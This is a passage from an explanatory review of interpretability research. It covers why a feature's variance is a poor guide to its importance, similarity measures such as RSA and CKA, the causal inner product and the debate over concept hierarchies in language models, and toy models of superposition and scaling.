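In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in half the inputs and the other in 10 percent. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the networks learned all four perfectly. The team suggests that a common feature gets learned earlier because it receives more training updates. But some of the difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. A rare feature therefore explains only 36 percent as much variance as a common one whose two averages are equally far apart.

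Transformers showed similar patterns, with some exceptions. The team trained them to read a string of letters and report eight of its features in sequence. Just before the output, simpler features and those reported earlier generally explained more variance. With strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature again explained the most variance just before the output, but nesting depth explained the most in the part of the network that reads the input. With English sentences, the number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained. For example, which noun played a given role explained far more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural.

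Image networks were less consistent. In plain convolutional networks, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most, even though they too learned colour first. When the images contained three objects instead of one, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in the ResNets. Even in the small bit-reading networks, the hard feature could account for more variance than the easy one if the networks trained to convergence with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training). A large share of variance is therefore not a reliable sign that a feature is easy, let alone important.

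These networks are small and their tasks are artificial. According to Lampinen and colleagues, a parallel study of ResNets trained on ordinary photographs found that simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions. If that is typical, variance may be a better guide to importance in practical networks than in these experiments, which were designed to make the features equally important.

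### Principal components

Researchers often plot embeddings along the two principal axes with the most variance. For the network with one easy and one hard feature, this plot shows clean clusters for the easy feature and no sign of parity. Parity appears on the third axis, so a reader who sees only this plot could reasonably conclude that the network does something very simple. Each extra easy feature that a network learns pushes parity one axis further, to the sixth when there are four easy features.

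The team also passed a simplified embedding, made from only the top few axes, to the output layer. With two axes, the network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but no better than chance on parity. It needed at least four axes to exceed chance on parity.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, ran a similar test on the language model GPT-2, in blocks 3 to 8:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
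|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Losing a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output responds to a change in that direction. In the example with amplitudes of 3 and 1, the readout weights are 1/3 and 1. If sensitivity is the squared weight, the products are 9 × 1/9 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1, so the two features are equally important, as they should be.

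The variance percentages in the table are probably misleading, because GPT-2 has massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single principal axis accounted for 97 percent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, but only 4 percent without the first token of each text. Most of the "95 percent" may therefore come from the difference between the first token and all the others. This makes Salfati's result less surprising and is another reason not to judge a simplified model by the variance it retains.

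*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic study, intervened on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It split the model's vector for a concept into a small part, with only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, and the rest. The small part was a combination of directions chosen for their average effect on the words the model goes on to produce. The study then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped one part of the vector for the corresponding part of another sport's. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest, scaled to the same size.

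The researchers selected the small part for its effect on words, so it was bound to have some advantage in a naming test. A direction's importance depends on what the model is doing, and the other 93 percent may well matter for different behaviour, since the model could still write fluently with these word-related directions suppressed.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that directions selected by the same averaging method can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The paper also measures how strongly small changes at a middle layer affect the last layer in open models, and finds that changes along the principal axes have larger effects than changes in random directions. So variance seems to carry some information about influence, though this isn't guaranteed.

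### Comparing two networks

The same imbalance can make networks that compute different things look alike. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between the embeddings of every pair of inputs in each of two networks, then correlates the two lists of distances.

The network that stores (3a, b) has four possible embeddings and therefore six distances. They are 2 for pairs that differ only in b, 6 for pairs that differ only in a, and 6.32 for pairs that differ in both. A network that stores only a has distances of zero for the first kind and equal distances for the other two. Its correlation with the two-feature network is almost perfect:

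| Amplitudes of a and b | Correlation with a network storing only a | Correlation with a network storing only b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.998 | −0.44 |

With so few inputs, two networks that share no features get −0.50, so −0.44 indicates almost no similarity. Yet the two-feature network computes b as accurately as a.

Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. In RSA, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard features even looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. This is partly because networks can encode a hard feature in different ways. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave similar results, so ignoring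 the vectors' lengths doesn't solve the problem.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another popular similarity measure, has the same weakness. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of lowest variance. CKA didn't detect a difference until 97 percent of the components were gone. By then, classifiers trained on the embeddings had dropped from 80 to 63 percent accuracy, with chance at 50 percent. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that a component's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance, so a component with nine times the variance of another has 81 times the influence.

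This also matters in neuroscience, where researchers use RSA to compare networks with brains. They often take the similarity between two people's brains as the highest score a model could reach. Lampinen and colleagues point out that if two brains encode a hard feature in incompatible ways, a model could reach that score without computing the feature.

### Computing with encrypted representations

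The networks so far have a linear output layer, so parity has to be linearly readable just before it. In general, though, a system can compute with a feature that leaves no visible pattern in its representations. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A simplified scheme works with whole numbers. To encrypt a bit m, choose a secret odd number p, a random number q and a small random number r, and calculate

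c = pq + 2r + m

Anyone who knows p can decrypt c by dividing it by p. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. With p = 101, two encryptions of 1 might be 714 (q = 7, r = 3) and 409 (q = 4, r = 2). Their sum, 1,123, leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the parity of 1 and 1. Their product, 292,026, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, because both bits are 1. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any logical circuit, provided the remainders stay below p. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and extra steps to keep them below p.

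To anyone who doesn't know p, the encrypted numbers look unrelated to the bits. For example, 714 and 409 both stand for 1, although one is even and the other odd. If q varies widely, the random multiple of p accounts for nearly all the variance and the bit for almost none, yet adding four encrypted bits still gives their parity exactly.

Computing on encrypted data proves that a computation doesn't need readable representations, but it isn't evidence that trained networks work this way. Such computation is very slow, and the team suggests that practical limits like this may push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats.

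### Decoding and intervention

Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that analysing representations is useless. They treat a pattern of activity as representing something if researchers can reliably decode it from the pattern and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that decoding alone shows that information is available, not that the network uses it.

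Both features in the small network pass this test. In the 2024 experiments, the team added or subtracted multiples of m₁ − m₀, the difference between a feature's two average embeddings. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the other. Parity needed a smaller change than the easy feature, as its smaller variance would suggest, and only a very large change along parity's direction disturbed the easy feature. Each direction was equally necessary for the network's output on its own feature, although parity's had about a tenth of the variance.

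Variance can also affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished embeddings to predict a label that the easy feature and parity predicted equally well. The classifiers used the two features about equally when both were weak clues, but relied much more on the easy feature when both were strong clues. This may be because the effect of a gradient descent step grows with the square of a feature's amplitude. In the example with amplitudes of 3 and 1, the influence of a on the output at first grows nine times as fast as that of b.

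Interventions don't fully remove the bias towards high-variance features, because researchers usually choose which features to intervene on with methods that share that bias, such as regression and principal components. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the effect of another that normally contributes, which makes the first look like the only cause. The 2025 paper therefore recommends starting from a full description of what the system does. In the small network, a researcher who knew that it outputs parity would see that changing the easy feature never affects that output, and would keep looking for a feature that does.

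## Orthogonal concept directions in language models

Lampinen and colleagues could change their small network's answer about one feature without changing its answer about the other. In language models, some researchers expect concepts that can vary independently like this to have directions at right angles. But angles depend on the coordinates, which training doesn't fix. One group therefore chose coordinates in which independent concepts should be orthogonal, and reported that hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog form a simple shape in them. Critics then found much the same shape in random lists of words.

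### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) study the last step of a language model, in which the model scores each token by the inner product of the context's final vector λ and the token's row γ of the unembedding matrix. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as king and queen or man and woman. The concept male → female has a direction if the differences for all these pairs, including γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man), point the same way.

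In practice they average the differences between paired words. They tested this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 by comparing each pair's difference with the average of the others. For nearly every concept, the differences matched much more closely than those between random pairs of words. The clearest exception was thing → part, as in bus and seats.

Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values is possible. Male → female and English → French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English → French and English → Russian are not separable, because they can't vary independently.

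There is no reason to expect separable concepts to be orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, because transformations that preserve the model's function can change the angles between vectors without changing the training loss. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore define a causal inner product as any inner product under which all separable concepts are orthogonal.

To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free parameter per dimension. They have no principle for choosing within the family, so they take the simplest member:

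⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the rows over the whole vocabulary. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the rows and then taking ordinary inner products:

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − average row)

Suppose a vocabulary has four words with the rows king (0,0), queen (2,0), roi (1,1) and reine (3,1). The direction for male → female is (2,0) and the direction for English → French is (1,1), so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.71. The covariance matrix has variances of 1.25 and 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25, and its inverse has the rows (1,−1) and (−1,5). Multiplying (1,1) by the inverse gives (0,4), whose ordinary inner product with (2,0) is zero, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

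The same matrix converts a concept direction into a vector that can be added to the context vector to change the model's output. Adding (2,0) directly would raise the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 4, but also that of "roi" relative to "king" by 2. Multiplying (2,0) by the inverse first gives (2,−2), which still raises "queen" by 4 but leaves "roi" level with "king". In LLaMA-2, adding increasing amounts of such a vector to the context vector for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

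Orthogonality alone is weaker evidence for the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product too, although the causal one did better. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product captured the concepts' relationships. Gradient descent may explain why ordinary angles sometimes work. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can favour solutions in which independent concepts are nearly orthogonal, even though the loss doesn't require this.

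Some pairs among the 27 concepts were far from orthogonal, which Park and colleagues attribute to similar meanings. Much of this overlap could instead come from shared words. If E, F and G are unrelated, orthogonal vectors of equal length for an English, a French and a German word, the contrasts F − E and G − F have a cosine of −0.5 because both contain F. English → French did overlap with French → German and French → Spanish, and it was nearly orthogonal to German → Spanish, with which it shares no language. Unrelated word vectors would produce the same pattern.

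### Hierarchies and simplices

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to them. Ideally, the animal vector has the same inner product with every animal word and an inner product of zero with every other word. If the inner product were larger for "dog" than for "cat", using the vector to make animal words more likely would also favour "dog" over "cat". The size of the shared inner product also gives the vector a natural length, which the earlier concept directions lacked.

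From this they derive a rule for a category and its subcategories:

animal ⊥ (mammal − animal)

Adding the animal vector should make animals more likely without changing the odds of mammals relative to other animals. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a perpendicular vector that distinguishes mammals from other animals. For example, animal could be (2,0), mammal (2,1) and bird (2,−1). Mammal and animal aren't orthogonal, and mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because they share the animal component.

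The second claim is that the vectors of k mutually exclusive categories form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish were on one line, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird.

The team tested both claims on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, each represented by a vector with 2,048 coordinates. They took 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and estimated a vector for each with linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which a category's words have nearly equal values and stand apart from other words. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own was close to zero with whitening, but not without it.

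### The same pictures from nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on other inputs. They first tested lists of emotion words, expecting joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction because joy and sadness are opposites, but the values clustered around zero. They then made five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each (one included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine"), and these gave the same kind of right angles and simplices as the animals. Finally, they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers, and the animal categories still produced the pattern.

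A simplex is not evidence of a meaningful category, because random vectors form one too. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and three random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are practically never on a line. Golechha and colleagues add that an unrelated vector is very unlikely to fall inside the simplex.

In the plots, though, the words of each nonsense category also gathered near their own corner. This can happen because the plots use the same words that determined the category vectors. After whitening, a typical word vector has a squared length of 2,048, and the average of 100 such vectors chosen at random has a length of about √(2,048/100), or 4.5. Each word contributes a hundredth of this average, which gives it a value of about 4.5 along the average's direction, with a standard deviation of about 1. Words outside the list have values around zero with the same spread. A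 random list therefore separates cleanly from the rest of the vocabulary, but a word added to the list after the average was computed would not.

### Whitening with enough dimensions and with too few

Golechha and colleagues also argue theoretically that if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. Every invented hierarchy then satisfies the rule.

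Their example has six tokens, a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If the whitened tokens are perpendicular and have length 1, the vectors for blegg and lant, leaving out the zeros for d, e and f, are:

blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓)

lant = (1, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓)

The inner product of blegg with lant − blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The calculation uses nothing about what the tokens mean or how the model uses them. (If whitening also subtracts the mean, as Park's formula does, the tokens have pairwise cosines of −1/5, but this inner product is still zero.)

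Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that they will still be nearly orthogonal, because random directions in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02. Whitening gives real token vectors the same typical cosine, even though they aren't random. The squared inner products of n whitened vectors in d dimensions, including each vector with itself, always sum to n²d. If the vectors have equal lengths, the mean squared cosine is therefore 1/d, regardless of what the model has learned.

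This argument doesn't extend to the vectors of whole categories, because averaging magnifies small similarities. Suppose 100 mammal words have an average cosine of 0.05 with one another. The squared length of their average is then 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595 times that of a single word, and the component they share accounts for 84 percent of that squared length. Related categories can therefore still have similar vectors after whitening. The argument does show that near-zero cosines alone are poor evidence for a theory that predicts zero, since random vectors would have them too.

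### The reply

Kiho Park answered that the joy and sadness plot showed joy words in the plane of the sadness and emotion vectors, and didn't contain a direction for joy. When Park estimated both directions from the critics' lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22. For random directions, that would be about ten standard deviations above the mean of zero, so the joy and sadness directions are neither orthogonal nor opposite. A positive value is reasonable for words that fit many of the same contexts, such as "She was overcome with". Park also reported a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy, but this adds little, because the cosine would be 0.71 if joy and sadness were unrelated vectors of equal length.

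In Park's framework, adding the vector joy − sadness replaces sadness with joy, and subtracting it does the reverse. This counts against Golechha and colleagues' worry that a model can't be steered in both directions if its vectors for opposite concepts look orthogonal.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the team added several. The first replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent and child − parent was then far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimensionality alone doesn't produce the result. That conclusion is right, but the baseline is weak. If child and parent are unrelated and equally long, child − parent contains the parent with a minus sign, which gives a cosine of −0.71. The cosine is zero only if the child contains the parent's vector at full length.

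The second baseline shuffled the unembedding rows among the tokens. This removes all meaning but keeps set inclusion, so every word in the shuffled "mammal" list is still in the shuffled "animal" list. The cosines stayed near zero, which showed that set inclusion alone had produced the orthogonality, for the same reason as in the blegg example. The original result therefore could not distinguish a meaningful hierarchy from an arbitrary one.

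The team therefore estimated each category from a random 70 percent of its words, chosen separately for each category. The cosines stayed close to zero with the real rows but moved away from it with the shuffled rows. According to the paper, even −0.2 is a large value in so many dimensions.

The size of the shift follows from the overlap between the samples. Suppose a parent has 100 random words, 50 of which form the child, and each word vector has a squared length of 1. With all the words, the inner product of the child's and parent's averages is 50/(50 × 100) = 0.010. The parent's squared length is also 1/100 = 0.010, so the difference is zero, and so is the cosine. With 70 percent samples, the child has 35 words and the parent 70, and they share about 24.5. The inner product is still 24.5/(35 × 70) = 0.010, but the parent's squared length rises to 1/70 = 0.014, and the cosine becomes −0.24.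 For a child with a tenth of the parent's words, it would be −0.10.

### Which results survive

The split-data test shows that set inclusion among random words can't fully explain the orthogonality. Real categories pass the test because their words share a component, which keeps their average nearly the same whichever words are sampled. But the shuffling destroyed both the categories and the hierarchy, so the comparison can't show which of them the orthogonality depends on.

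A simple calculation suggests that coherent categories may be enough to make a parent vector orthogonal to the difference between child and parent, even in an invented hierarchy. Suppose the averages for "mammal" and "vehicle", u and v, are orthogonal and equally long, and someone merges the two equal-sized lists into an invented parent. The parent is then (u + v)/2, and mammal − parent is (u − v)/2. Their inner product is (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/4 = 0. The invented hierarchy would probably pass the split-data test too, because both averages are stable.

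An algebraic identity also helps explain the pattern. If a parent's vector is the average of its words, and its children divide those words among them, the inner products of the parent with child − parent must average to zero when weighted by the number of words in each child. For example, two equally large children at (3,1) and (1,2) have a parent at (2,1.5), and the inner products are 1.25 and −1.25. These average to zero even though neither difference is orthogonal to the parent. The spread of the individual cosines is therefore more informative than their mean. The published vectors aren't plain averages, so the identity holds only approximately for them, although the team describes the two kinds of vector as similar.

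Two other results in the 2024 paper give better evidence of meaningful geometry. When Park and colleagues estimated a category's vector from 70 percent of its words, the remaining words had values along it close to the predicted 1, while random words had values close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words' values also fell to about 0, which rules out the overfitting that could explain the nonsense pictures. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had similar vectors in the real model but nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling. An invented parent category that grouped mammals with vehicles would fail this similarity test.

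The paper also reports an intervention, in which the team added a contrast between two parent categories to the context vector and calculated the change in the log odds between pairs of words:

| Contrast added | Change between its two sides | Contrast within one side | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
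| Scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average effects are as predicted. Control is less precise for individual words, since a shift of one standard deviation in the first row changes the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by a factor of 3.4. The table also depends on the geometry, because the change in log odds at the last layer is exactly the inner product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' rows, whatever the context. The team used all the words both to estimate these vectors and to calculate the effects.

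In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between languages in three models. They acknowledge the critics' point that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they interpret only the departures from it, which tend to involve related languages. They also report that the four Germanic languages form a simplex, but four random vectors would form one too. Adding their language vectors changed the models' scores for words but had only a limited effect on the text the models wrote.

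The method covers only the last layer and concepts that single tokens can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and uses maps between layers instead.

### A hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the proposed similarity between the vectors of related categories from how often words appear near each other. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often, after allowing for how common each word is. On average, this association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words.

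Word2vec's vectors approximately reproduce such a table of associations through their inner products, so the table's eigenvectors determine the principal axes. A small example with four words shows what follows. Let each word have an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its sibling and 0.1 with the other two words:

| Pattern over bird, fish, flower, tree | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
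| +, +, +, + | Nothing | 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 |
| +, +, −, − | Animals from plants | 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| +, −, 0, 0 | Bird from fish | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| 0, 0, +, − | Flower from tree | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The broad division has more variance than the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for symmetric binary trees when the association is positive and decreases with distance. They find the predicted pattern in word2vec and in Gemma-2B's unembedding matrix.

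Park's right angle also follows from the same table. If the animal vector is the average of bird and fish, its inner product with bird is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Its squared length is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, also 0.7, so bird − animal is orthogonal to animal. This result requires only the symmetry between bird and fish, not a special mechanism for hierarchies in the model.

This account predicts more than the original one, because it also gives the order of the principal axes and applies to models much simpler than a transformer. The geometry still matters to behaviour. The unembedding rows directly determine token scores, so similar rows for birds and fish affect the output whatever caused the similarity.

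### Moving concepts between languages

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) gave the causal inner product a more demanding test by applying it to a task it wasn't designed for. They tried to convert a concept's vector in one language into the corresponding vector in another. The usual approach is to find the rotation that best aligns the two sets of vectors. Before doing this, they whitened each language's vectors using the covariance of that language's unembedding rows. They scored each converted vector by its cosine with the concept's real vector in the second language.

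The matched-spectrum baseline keeps the covariance matrix's eigenvalues but replaces its eigenvectors with random ones, so whitening stretches space by the same amounts but in arbitrary directions. If the directions of the causal geometry matter, the real matrix should do better than this baseline.

Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real eigenvectors beat plain rotation in 50.3 percent of comparisons, and whitening with random eigenvectors did so in 51.0 percent. The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, and the difference between the two versions was not significant (p = 0.95). The paper suggests that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions, but win rates this close to 50 percent leave practically no benefit to explain. The result is evidence against this use of the causal inner product. It is weaker evidence about orthogonality within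 one language, partly because Acharya and colleagues took their concept vectors from the model's activations and not from the unembedding rows.

While analysing the eigenvectors, they noticed that these activation-based concept vectors lie mostly in directions where the unembedding rows vary little. They added directions in order of decreasing variance until they had captured half of a concept vector's squared length. On average, this took directions containing 93 percent of the total variance, compared with 76 percent for random vectors. The effect ranged from 99.7 versus 71 percent in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to no difference by this measure in Llama-3.2-3B.

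Subtracting the activations of paired words could create such a pattern, because it cancels whatever the two words share, and the shared part may have high variance. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with linear classifiers and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into separate features), neither of which involves subtraction. Both methods gave the same pattern in the models where they worked, but the classifiers failed on Gemma-2-9B.

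Differences between unembedding rows, by contrast, lay mostly in high-variance directions. The paper calls this a "dual geometry" and proposes that transformers may move concepts into low-variance directions, where changing them disturbs grammar less. Consistent with this, adding a concept vector's high-variance part raised perplexity more than adding its low-variance part in Gemma and Llama. But in the Qwen2.5 family, information about parts of speech was stronger in the low-variance directions, which doesn't fit the proposal.

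Park, Choe and Veitch's theory predicts a contrast of this kind. In their theory, a concept's context vector is its unembedding direction multiplied by Σ⁻¹, which divides each component by the variance in that direction. If the variances are 9 and 1, the unembedding direction (3,1) becomes (⅓,1), and the share of squared length in the high-variance direction falls from 90 percent to 10 percent. The match is only qualitative, because the activations come from isolated words, whereas the theory requires carefully paired contexts. A direct test would multiply each measured row difference by Σ⁻¹ and check whether the result points the same way as the measured activation difference, with the matched-spectrum matrices as the baseline.

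## Models whose equations contain lengths, angles and covariance

Right angles between concept vectors are hard to interpret because random vectors and overlapping word lists produce them too. Geometry is a much stronger candidate for a mechanism when lengths and angles appear in the equation for a model's loss or output, because we can then calculate the effect of changing an angle.

### The loss of a small autoencoder

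Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. In a real network, a feature might be the presence of a floppy ear in a photograph. Here each feature xᵢ is a random number that is usually 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. There are n features but only m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx

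x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the vector for feature i. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Geometry enters through WᵀW. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the feature vectors, and the other entries are their dot products. If only feature i is active, with value v, and every importance is 1, the loss is

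(v − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² v + bᵢ))² + Σ over j ≠ i of ReLU((Wⱼ · Wᵢ) v + bⱼ)²

The first term depends on the length of the feature's own vector. A length near 1 lets the network recover the feature, and a length of 0 means the network does not represent it. The second term is interference, the false signal that feature i produces in the outputs for other features.

In this model, if the features are independent and have the same variance, the covariance trace of the hidden vectors is that variance times the sum of the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖². These lengths tend to be close to 0 or 1, so the sum is roughly the number of features that the network represents.

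### Five features in two dimensions

A network with five features and two hidden numbers stored the features differently depending on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular vectors and ignored the other three. When all five were equally important and each was active 5 percent of the time, their vectors formed a regular pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

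In a regular pentagon, each vector has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. The outputs can then be worked out by hand:

| Calculation | Outputs for the five features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| WᵀWx alone | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 1.50 |
| With ReLU | 1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309 | 0.19 |
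| With ReLU and a bias of −0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| With ReLU, a bias of −0.447 and vectors of length 1.20 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the error is 1.50, which is worse than the error of 1 from outputting nothing. This fits Elhage and colleagues' general result that superposition never helps in a linear network. The ReLU removes the negative interference. A negative bias removes the positive interference but also weakens the true signal, and longer vectors compensate for this weakening.

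The compensation is exact only when the feature's value is 1. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. Still, averaged over all values from 0 to 1, the bias and longer vectors halve the error, from 0.064 to 0.032. If the network instead stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors and ignored the fifth, its average error would be 0.067, all from the ignored feature. Ignoring a feature adds less error if the feature is rarer, and the team found that making one feature rare enough turned the pentagon into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature's vector at zero.

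The pentagon works badly when several features are active at once. If the first and third features equal 1, unit vectors with no bias give the outputs 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0 and 0. The largest output belongs to the second feature, which is inactive. But when each feature is active 5 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the inputs with any active feature have only one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proves that with a suitable bias, networks of this kind can recover exactly which features are active in sparse inputs. In its constructions, the feature vectors have nearly equal lengths and small overlaps, and the bias is slightly negative.

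The mean cosine is a poor summary even here. It is −0.25 for the pentagon and −0.33 for two opposite pairs, yet the pairs produce no interference when only one feature is active. The mean squared cosines are also similar, at 0.375 and 0.333. Interference on such inputs depends on how large the positive cosines are, because the ReLU discards the negative ones.

### Why the angles have a fixed meaning

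The same matrix W maps the features into the hidden vector and, transposed, maps them back out, so stretching a hidden coordinate can change the output. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns the feature vector (1,0) into (2,0). This raises its squared length, which multiplies the feature in the output, from 1 to 4. If the feature vectors span the hidden space, the only linear transformations of that space that leave WᵀW unchanged are rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles.

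A separate readout matrix could undo the stretch, but the cosine between the first two feature vectors would still rise from 0.309 to 0.545. Interference would stay the same, because it depends on the dot product between the vector that reads one feature and the vector that writes another, which remains 0.309. Elhage and colleagues say that using one matrix to both write and read features avoids ambiguity about which direction represents a feature. The angles in their network therefore have a fixed meaning partly because the team chose to use a single matrix.

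Researchers can also intervene on these networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Increasing superposition by making the features sparser made a network more vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes in its input. Changing the network's robustness also changed the amount of superposition. The paper notes that superposition can't be measured exactly in real models, because nobody has a list of their true features. Elhage and colleagues likewise call it "very unclear" what to generalise from their networks to real ones.

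### Overlaps and the benefit of width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tried to make that connection for scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. They gave the toy model up to 10,240 features with different frequencies and varied the number of hidden dimensions, m. They controlled superposition through the lengths of the feature vectors. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors of many rare features to zero, while a reversed version pulled every vector towards length 1.

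With weak superposition, the loss came mostly from the ignored features and depended on how quickly feature frequencies fell. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, for three quite different patterns of feature frequency. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, where 1 means that doubling the width halves the loss.

This exponent follows from geometry. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the mean squared cosine is at least

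(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is 0.375 for the pentagon and close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Interference enters the loss as a square, so if the vectors spread out about as well as they can, the loss should fall as 1/m. (When a few features are much more frequent than the rest, the loss falls faster.)

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row of the unembedding matrix as the feature vector. The mean squared cosine between rows roughly followed 1/m. When they allowed a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset, the loss fell as a power of m with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

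Both exponents are close to the predicted 1, though about two standard errors below it. Wider models are usually deeper too, so width may not account for all of the improvement. The team acknowledges this and argues that the loss due to limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but didn't measure that loss separately.

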